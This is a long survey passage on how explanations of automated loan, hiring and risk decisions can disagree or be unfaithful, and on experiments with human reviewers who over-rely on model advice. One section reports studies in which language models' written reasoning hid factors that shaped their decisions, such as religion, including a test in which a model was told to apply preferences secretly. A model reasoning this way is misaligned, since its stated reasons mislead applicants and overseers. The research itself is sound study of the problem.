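Suppose one explanation names the arrears as the main reason and another names the low income. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the named fact is kept, and a smaller loss is better. The loss is 0.30 for the arrears and 0.60 for the low income, so the arrears explanation ranks higher. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the named fact is removed, and a larger fall is better. The score falls by 0.05 without the arrears and by 0.30 without the low income, so the low-income explanation ranks higher. The two measures disagree because arrears raise the score on their own, while a low income matters only because the loan is large.

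Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third measure designed for attributions. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that someone has to specify the rest for each use. An applicant who wants to know whether clearing her arrears would help needs comprehensiveness, which shows that clearing them would barely change her score, but she needs sufficiency to learn whether the arrears count against her on their own. American lenders must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, a phrase that could call for either measure. Shanklin and colleagues examined one US bank's proposal to pick these reasons by their average Shapley contribution, and found that the purpose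 of refusal notices supports some of the proposal's choices and leaves others open.

A claim that a method is faithful therefore means little unless readers know how faithfulness was measured. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) gave exact SHAP values five out of five for naming all the relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones, and gave LIME two. They scored the methods by revising ChatGPT drafts based on the literature, so the scores are expert opinions and carry less weight than measurements.

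### Different methods on the same model

On loan-default data with 17 inputs, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ordered them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that listed four reasons could mention home ownership or leave it out, depending on the method. These rankings cover all applicants together, so they do not show how often the methods differ for an individual applicant.

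Krishna, Han and colleagues began this line of research with *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which studied individual predictions. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person.

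Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 American defendants, with seven inputs each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German loan data with 20 inputs. On images, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches of each picture, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The four methods that scored single pixels disagreed strongly, and two of them had a correlation of 0.001.

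*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these comparisons prove little, because the methods calculate different quantities and should not be expected to agree. The objection is fair, since LIME estimates how the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP compares her with a group of other people, and both can be right about the same model. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that the methods' numbers were not comparable, but they still expected the same inputs to rank highest. An applicant is in a worse position, because a letter that lists her "main reasons" does not identify which quantity the lender calculated.

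### Rerunning the same method

The same method can also give different explanations of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on a neural network's confident refusal of a loan, without changing the model or the applicant's data. The first run gave the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three inputs. The second gave savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

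This happens because programs usually estimate Shapley values, often with a random sample of 100 people as the comparison group. In the earlier example, the attribution for the applicant's lack of a permanent job was −0.75 times the share of the comparison group with permanent jobs. If half of all applicants have permanent jobs, about seven samples in ten will contain between 45 and 55 such people, giving an attribution between −0.34 and −0.41. Shifts of this size can reorder inputs whose attributions are close together. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations could look stable when they measured the distance between the numbers, even though the top inputs had changed.

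The experiments covered several types of model on four datasets with between 392 and 45,960 people. Retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones. Explanations could be unstable even for confident predictions. Replacing the random sample SHAP uses for comparison with a few typical profiles reduced the variation, but could produce explanations far from those based on everyone in the training data. Brute-force computation is also slow, with one set of explanations for 9,000 people taking about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

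A lender with 400 decision trees can avoid this randomness, because an exact calculation exists for trees. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) ran this calculation ten times on the same input and got the same attributions each time. The lender still has to choose a comparison group and a model.

Counterfactual explanations raise a different stability problem. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a bank tells a refused applicant to raise her account balance to $14,000. She assumes the advice will still hold when she reapplies two years later, but the model may treat the combination of her new age and balance differently. This matters more for recourse than for contestation, where the lender can correct her inputs and rerun the model that refused her.

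### Different models that reach the same decision

Thackshanaramana also asked whether models that make the same prediction about a person do so for the same reasons. The study trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP rankings for people on whom all five agreed. The rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, and the models differed on at least one of the top three inputs in 76.8%.

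On data about American incomes, a tree-based model and a linear model made the same predictions, but their explanations differed. The tree-based model's top inputs were marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the linear model's were years of education, sex and age. Someone looking for sex discrimination would have found a warning sign only in the linear model's explanation.

These figures may overstate the problem. The linear model was right 79.2% of the time on average and the best tree-based model 82.7%, so they were not quite equally accurate. The study also used different versions of SHAP for the two kinds of model, which may explain some of the disagreement. The correlation was 0.26 higher between two tree-based models than between a tree-based and a linear model. When Thackshanaramana used LIME instead on five of the datasets, this difference fell to 0.08.

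### How many people get different decisions

Predictive multiplicity is more serious for the decision subject, because equally accurate models disagree about the decision itself. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measured it on records of American defendants. Among 500 decision trees of comparable accuracy, at least one tree disagreed with the others for 48% of people. When a program listed every sufficiently accurate tree of a certain simple type, it found over two million, and the figure rose to 52%.

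One dissenting tree among two million is enough to put a person in the 52%, so the figure does not mean that half the decisions were coin flips. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore propose a conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority, which would be 0.38 for the applicant whom 38 of 100 models approved. The 52% also depends on how far below the best model's accuracy a model can fall and still be counted. In their test on American employment data, the best tree was right 77.6% of the time, and they included any tree within ten percentage points of that. A lender could reasonably reject a model that is right only 68% of the time, so disagreement from such models is weak evidence against the lender's decision.

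Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used a much stricter margin and found less conflict. They used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons to build points tables that predict whether a prisoner will return to prison within five years. They kept 78 tables whose performance on the training data was within about one percentage point of the best they had found. The tables gave quite different weights to the same facts, but all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and two tables chosen at random agreed on 91%.

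Equally accurate models can disagree often. If 78 models each got 30% of people wrong and spread their mistakes as evenly as possible, two random models would agree on only 57% of people. The Catalan tables agreed more often because they tended to make the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra conditions may have contributed to this agreement. Those conditions prevented any adverse fact from lowering the risk score and required similar error rates across groups.

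Disagreement between the tables is still a problem for the remaining 30% or so of people. Since overall agreement is 91%, the tables must disagree about these people as much as if 14 of the 78 opposed the other 64. Most of these people were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the tables produces. Compared with the average single table, this cut the share of non-reoffenders whom the model labelled as likely reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%.

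A person's conflict ratio is more useful for a review than either overall figure, and an organisation can estimate it without training millions of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset whose true ratios they knew. Estimates from 200 models trained on different random samples of the data were fairly close to the true ratios, but training 10,000 models on one unchanged dataset missed much of the conflict. A lender that retrains on the same data with new random settings may therefore conclude too quickly that its decisions are robust.

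### Who chooses the explanation

A lender often has many true explanations to choose from. Bordt, Finck and colleagues counted more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a German loan dataset (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022). A lender that wants its refusals upheld can easily avoid giving any explanation that would expose an error in the applicant's file.

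By contrast, a developer looking for faults in its own model benefits from picking the most revealing explanation. The lender can also influence which explanations are available before it refuses anyone, when it designs the model. Bordt and colleagues compared two models of a typical person's credit risk that had reached the same decision, and found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. Other researchers have shown that a developer can deliberately make explanations misleading.

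Even an honest lender has no neutral way to choose between two conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such pairs to people who work with explanation methods. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with enough access to check an explanation would usually do better to test the model's decisions directly.

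### Reasons that language models give in words

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If a model assesses a loan application, this text can read much like a caseworker's notes, but it may omit factors that affected the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. One language model suggested facts that might affect the decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. Another wrote two versions of each application that differed in that fact. The researchers counted a fact as a hidden influence if decisions shifted significantly in one direction between the versions and, where the decision changed, no more than 30% of the responses cited the fact as a reason.

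In a test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. When the decision changed with the applicant's religion, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An applicant who received the first explanation would try to dispute the ratio, even though it was correct.

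Two Gemma 3 models favoured formally written loan applications without citing the writing style. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by roughly three to five points without citing gender.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to apply preferences secretly. They detected 85% of these preferences, and raised no false alarms when they told the model to state its preferences openly. But a rewritten application may change more than the intended fact, and about a third of the detected effects had confidence intervals that included zero. The test could also overlook an applicant's background that affected the decision, because mentioning it only to call it irrelevant counted as citing it, which Grok 4.1 Fast often did. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

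The direction of such influences also varies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews studies that found a preference for white female-sounding names, less favourable advice for names associated with minorities and women, and bias against men in scoring CVs. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that realistic details about the job produced a bias of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, even when the instructions prohibited discrimination. An employer would therefore need to test its own model with its own instructions.

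Earlier tests planted a hint and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models trained to reason at length often followed such hints without acknowledging them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after they insert a serious mistake, the model probably did not depend on that step. The paper also summarises a study that found three reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, although the study used only one type of hint. By contrast, when Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a related ordinary one on loan applications, they found the same number of hidden influences in both.

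*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint that influenced the answer. In its tests, the hint is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, right or wrong, and the researchers examine the cases where the model switches to that answer. The argument has some force because every short account leaves something out. A caseworker who looks at an applicant's debts after a colleague's tip may describe her reasoning about the debts truthfully without mentioning the tip. The argument is weaker when the omitted fact is one the decision maker had no right to use. An applicant whose religion affected the result needs to know that, whether or not researchers would call the rest of the reasoning faithful.

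### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a pattern in a model's internal values that tracks a characteristic such as race, change that pattern, and see whether the decisions change. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks as confirming that internal representations of demographic characteristics cause biases like the ones they found. That work fills a gap in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, which cannot fully separate the effect of a characteristic from other differences between the two versions of an application.

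Such inspection requires access to the model's internal values, which applicants and outside auditors often lack. Researchers must also suspect a characteristic before they can look for it. A positive result shows that the characteristic influences decisions in general, but it does not give an applicant the full explanation of her refusal that she would need from a decision letter.

### The double-standard objection

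People also make up reasons after they have decided. John Zerilli and others call it a double standard to demand a faithful account from a machine but accept a merely plausible one from an official. The Wisconsin case gives this objection some support, because the justices could not test the trial judge's statement that the risk score had made no difference to the sentence.

The usual reply is that institutions can question a human and hold that person to the stated reason. Bordt and colleagues note that people come to trust someone's explanations by testing them over time, and that an explainer who expects further questions has a reason to tell the truth. If a caseworker cites arrears as the reason for a refusal, a supervisor can also ask why she approved another applicant with the same arrears. These checks don't require anyone to know what the explainer was really thinking.

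Questioning a language model is much less useful than questioning a caseworker. The model will produce another explanation on request, but a fact that influenced its first answer without appearing in it may influence the second in the same way. A caseworker may also give a false answer, but she has a record of earlier decisions to defend and can face consequences for misleading her supervisor.

Models are easier to test than people. Arcuschin and colleagues could show a model two versions of 2,500 applications, whereas a caseworker would soon notice the repetition. An employer could therefore detect a 3.7-point preference related to religion in a model, but would probably never detect one that size in a single member of staff. This benefits applicants only if someone with access to the model runs the test. An average preference also does not prove that religion decided a particular case,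 especially if the model's answers vary from run to run.

An organisation that uses a model can also be held to the reasons it gives, provided that it accepts responsibility for them. A lender could promise to withdraw any refusal whose stated reason turns out to be false. In the example with three facts, it would then have to reconsider an applicant who disproved the arrears, even though her refusal score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. A lender that reran the model and refused her again would be treating the arrears as a description of the score, and she would then have to disprove the next reason it gave.

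The double-standard objection is therefore persuasive against requiring explanations of a model's inner workings to be more accurate than people's explanations of their own reasoning. It is much weaker against requiring the lender to stand by the reason in its letter, since the lender can do that whether a caseworker or a model assessed the application.

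## Experiments on people who review machine decisions

Most safeguards against wrong automated decisions ultimately rely on a person who can overrule the model. To test how well people use this power, researchers give them cases to which the researchers know the answers, show them a model's advice, some of which is wrong, and check their final decisions. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance.

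An experiment can measure how many of a reviewer's decisions are right, or how many of the model's errors she corrects. These two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model is right in 75% of cases, and a reviewer working alone is right in 60%, regardless of whether the model is right. If she adopts the model's answer in a random half of cases, 67.5% of her decisions are right and she corrects 30% of the model's errors. If she adopts it in a random 80% of cases, 72% of her decisions are right but she corrects only 12% of the errors. Her employer would probably welcome the change, but it is bad for anyone the model has misjudged.

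### How people and models perform together

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether American defendants would miss their court date or reoffend before trial, and showed some of them a risk score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, workers who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. The score reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. In another experiment that year, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a model's advice.

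Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. Green also warned that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame for errors onto front-line staff. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a model. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) makes a similar case about the AI Act's oversight duties, and recommends tests, rather than a checklist, to see whether staff notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

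In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends this work, using AI agents to find new studies and extract their results, and estimates the gap at 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error overlap, so the two estimates don't show that human-AI combinations have got worse.

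Matching whichever of the person or the AI does better alone is a demanding standard, and a combination can miss it while still beating people alone, as Green and Chen's workers did. The finding more useful for review is that combinations outperformed the better partner when people were better than the AI, and did worse than it when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when advice about it is wrong. A lender usually buys a model because it predicts repayment better than the staff do, so staff involvement is most likely to reduce accuracy in that situation.

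### Bankers and recruiters with a biased model

Green and Chen's workers had no experience of bail decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) instead recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times and saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

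The applicants were members of the public who had already completed two tasks. Recruiters earned more if the person they picked had added up more sums in five minutes, and bankers earned more if the person they picked had repaid more of a small loan. One group of professionals decided without a model. A second group saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. A LIME explanation showed how each fact about an applicant had affected the grade. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned the third group that its model could lead them to discriminate.

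Participants chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap was two levels, the largest in the experiment. Despite the warning, they followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. The discriminatory model led them to pick fewer Italians, and it led men who would otherwise have favoured women to favour men. The fair model removed the preference for women, but German participants continued to favour Germans.

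The full report, JRC (2025), compares the results of participants' choices with what they would have achieved by following the advice.

| | No model | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to bankers, their own choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if they had followed the model | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums by recruiters' picks, their own choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
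| Sums if they had followed the model | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without a model, participants did no better than chance, so they had little of the skill needed to correct one. Experience of hiring may not help anyone guess who is quick at arithmetic. The table probably exaggerates the benefit of following the models, because the researchers had trained them on the same pool of applicants. But a warning about discrimination did not make people follow a model less, and that finding does not depend on how accurate the models were.

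Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants mostly showed algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject advice that would have helped) rather than automation bias. They also say that participants followed the discriminatory model more when it matched their own preferences. Their data support this second claim only weakly, because participants' preferences affected their choices about as much without a model as with one.

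Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective use of advice more directly in three Dutch experiments. Members of the public were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The JRC report cites this work as evidence that decision makers give extra weight to advice that confirms their biases. But the pattern disappeared when the experiment was repeated with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more careful. None of the three experiments found that people trusted an algorithm more than an expert. The JRC report also cites a study in which police officers followed advice more when it matched their professional intuition, so some officials probably do use advice selectively, but the evidence is mixed.

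### Reviewers working with language models

Advice from a language model usually comes as a fluent argument, which could make an error easier to spot or easier to believe. Several of the best recent experiments involve doctors.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they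 appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

In a second study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

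The physicians also rated whether the citations supported the model's answer. When their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already doubted her answer may have been more inclined to see support for the model's. Still, it seems plausible that a misleading source can lead an expert to abandon a correct judgment.

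The task in a third experiment comes closest to checking an administrative decision. American courts often issue default judgments, in which a creditor wins because the defendant never responded, and court staff are supposed to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to do these checks on real debt cases from Los Angeles. Half worked without AI, while the others saw a language model's assessment of whether each requirement was met, with a short explanation and quotations or tables from the case file.

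Students with the tool were right about 5.3 percentage points more often than students working alone and took 26% less time. On whether the papers proved the size of the debt, accuracy rose from 86% to 95%. In only 18 cases had the creditor asked for too much, and students with the tool caught 94% of these, compared with 61% for unaided students. They sometimes accepted a wrong verdict that unaided students would have rejected, but they caught most of the tool's errors. On six of the seven requirements, they were more accurate than unaided students and slightly more accurate than the tool alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found it uncommon for people with a tool to do better than both.

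### Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

The advice in the JRC, physician and court experiments came with explanations, but those experiments did not compare the same advice with and without an explanation. Studies that make this comparison often find that explanations make people follow advice more often, including when it is wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a model that combined photographs with technical details. The model was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the details, and some read a written explanation. When the two assessments agreed, showing them made people follow the advice more, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which agreement did not make the model more likely to be right. When the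 assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference. Explanations raised accuracy, but only because people followed a mostly correct model more often. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance and explanations added nothing.

The format of an explanation matters, but no format seems to suit everyone. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people whose first answer differed from the model's. With a text explanation, those new to AI switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time and those with experience 36.9%. The experienced group switched most often with bar charts, at 59.0%. In an experiment that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, a biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not reverse the drop. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing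 doctors a language model's chain of thought did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the estimate was very imprecise.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations do reduce over-reliance. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a correct answer paid. Finding the exit of a large maze takes minutes, but anyone can quickly check the AI's answer by tracing a drawn route, because a route to a false exit must break somewhere.

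Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simplified version of this idea, a reviewer checks the advice if

c < q × d × L

Here c is the time the check takes, q the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that checking would expose an error, and L the extra time she would later spend because of an undetected error. Suppose 5% of the advice is wrong and an undetected error adds an hour of work. A check that exposes 90% of errors saves her time on average if it takes less than 162 seconds, but one that exposes only 10% must take less than 18 seconds.

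The court tool did well on both effort and exposure. It might quote a sentence giving the date of the last payment, which a student could compare with the verdict in seconds. Explanations of car prices and skin conditions are harder to use this way. A reader can follow an argument that a car is overpriced but have no way to test it, and judging whether a medical passage supports a diagnosis takes much of the knowledge needed to make the diagnosis. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study that fits this account. In that study, explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept right ones and reject wrong ones.

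Some kinds of explanation therefore help the lender's reviewer much more than others. If she is told that arrears on a store card lowered the score and is given a link to the entry, she can compare the name and date of birth with the applicant's. If she is told only that a recent account contributed 30% of the refusal, she can check that the account is recent, but the file doesn't show whether 30% is right or whether 0.46 is a fair estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying. Even a faithful feature attribution may only make the score seem better justified.

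### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Correct suggestions probably improved ratings, so the gap is larger than the harm from wrong ones, but experience clearly protected radiologists only in part.

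Advice can also stop people from admitting that they are unsure. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could consult AI almost never withheld an answer, although most of its advice was wrong. They made more mistakes and felt more confident. Rewarding accuracy helped only partly. This matters in a review because a reviewer who has too little evidence should often ask the person for more.

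Reviewers also need information that the model lacks. The JRC gave its models and its participants the same facts by design, so participants could only weigh them differently. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied real decisions at an American child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. The study is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a model's errors in practice, although it was not a controlled experiment.

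Time pressure seems to increase the size of errors more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important 25% cut-off. This corrected a mistake 29 times and created one 38 times. They replaced a right judgment with a wrong one in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. The sample was too small for firm conclusions.

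Whether reviewers correct an error depends on the effort required as well as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An office creates a similar imbalance if it requires a written justification for every override but none for accepting the score.

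Such a rule may also make staff fear blame for overriding, but few experiments have tested this directly. In interviews after the main JRC experiment, 13 participants said they were there to represent their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and wanted clearer instructions on when to override. The JRC report also cites research suggesting that people feel little guilt about following a biased algorithm because they treat it as an authority.

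Being watched can also make people rely less on AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images over 50 rounds. When an observer could see how much they used AI recommendations, their use fell by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy by 2.7. They seem to have worried about looking dependent on the AI. A caseworker who has to explain every override may worry more about looking reckless, so what an organisation requires reviewers to explain probably matters more than whether it monitors them.

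Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarises a study of recruiters who appeared to be "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. One possible reason is that checking is less worthwhile when errors are rare. By the formula for checking, the check that was worth 162 seconds when 5% of the advice was wrong is worth 13 and a half minutes when 25% is wrong.

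When errors are rare, overrides are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 5% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, she corrects 30 of them but overturns 47 or 48 correct ones, which lowers overall accuracy. This could help explain the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better than the people. But without the review, those 30 applicants would have had no remedy, so the loss of accuracy is not by itself a reason to abolish it.

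Many of these problems arise without AI. Worledge and colleagues estimate that court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on a default-judgment case with more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

### What laboratory designs leave out

Many of these experiments used members of the public, who may rely on a model more than professionals do. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), online participants followed wrong AI labels on tutoring questions 75.5% of the time, while tutors followed them 66.0% of the time. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy changed their answers less often than the general public did. These differences suggest that lay samples exaggerate automation bias, though the results for radiologists show that it is also a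 real problem for experts.

The low stakes in these experiments may matter more. The JRC's recruiters earned an average of €6.00 from their choices and its bankers €4.40, and nobody lost a home or a job as a result. Decision makers outside the laboratory seem to override models often. *Man and machine* describes several field studies with frequent overrides, and one study cited in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Laboratory work on automation bias may therefore focus too much on reviewers who agree too readily, when reviewers in some offices override the model too readily.

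Researchers also include far more errors than most organisations would tolerate, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases. The share of wrong advice was 25% for the car prices, 30% for the later mammograms and 50% for the Pakistani doctors who saw flawed recommendations. Participants might become suspicious at those rates and catch more errors than they would at work. The share of cases that come with advice may also affect the results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more strongly to recommendations when more of their cases include them. If real judges behave this way, a trial that gives advice in half of the cases will underestimate how much advice would influence them if every case included it.

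None of these experiments tested a review that starts with a complaint, which is the most serious gap for contestation. Participants saw the model's advice before anyone had acted on it, and never heard from the person concerned. But the applicant with the namesake comes to the reviewer with proof of identity and a specific claim about one entry. The reviewer then has independent information, knows where to look and can check the claim easily, which should help her find the error.

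Errors are also more common among contested decisions if people who received wrong decisions are more likely to complain. Suppose 250 of 1,000 contested refusals are wrong. The reviewer who did more harm than good when she checked every refusal would correct 150 of them and mistakenly overturn 37 or 38 correct ones, even if the new evidence didn't improve her judgment.

Reviewing a complaint could be harder because the score and a colleague's decision may both anchor the reviewer, and she may not want to embarrass the colleague. If the new evidence is something the model did not use, such as a contract for a better job, she still has to judge how much it matters. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends that hiring experiments compare people working alone, people who see a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence. An experiment on complaints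 could use the same three groups, give half of each group a new document from the applicant, and make that document decisive in some cases and irrelevant in others.

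## Studies of people who receive explanations and contest decisions

A review that starts with a complaint happens only if the person affected suspects a mistake, finds something to support that suspicion and thinks a challenge is worth the trouble. But researchers have mostly measured whether decisions seem fair to the people who receive them, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) observe in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* An explanation can make a decision seem fairer without helping anyone correct a mistake.

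### How explanations affect the sense of fairness

In 2018, Binns and colleagues asked people about fictional automated decisions, including loan refusals and insurance quotes, and varied the style of explanation. Some participants objected to reducing a person to a percentage. The style mainly affected how just a decision seemed when the same participant saw several styles. Those participants thought it fairer to hear how much each input counted, or which change would have altered the result, than to hear about a similar past customer. Someone who applies for a loan usually gets only one explanation, so they can't compare styles.

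*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises other research in which explanations made automated decisions seem fairer and narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. This effect helps a lender whose refusals are correct, but it could also discourage a wrongly refused applicant from complaining. Fairness ratings alone cannot be used to tell these two cases apart.

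Two studies of loan decisions also examined review. Wang and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Yurrita and colleagues found in 2023 that people valued explanations and a chance to contest the decision, but that having a human supervisor made no difference to how fair they thought the decision was. Neither study varied how often the system made mistakes, so neither could show whether people wanted a review to get mistakes corrected.

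### What job applicants want from a hiring system

Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The researchers set this error rate and the other features independently and at random, so they could measure how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

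| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that applicants chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
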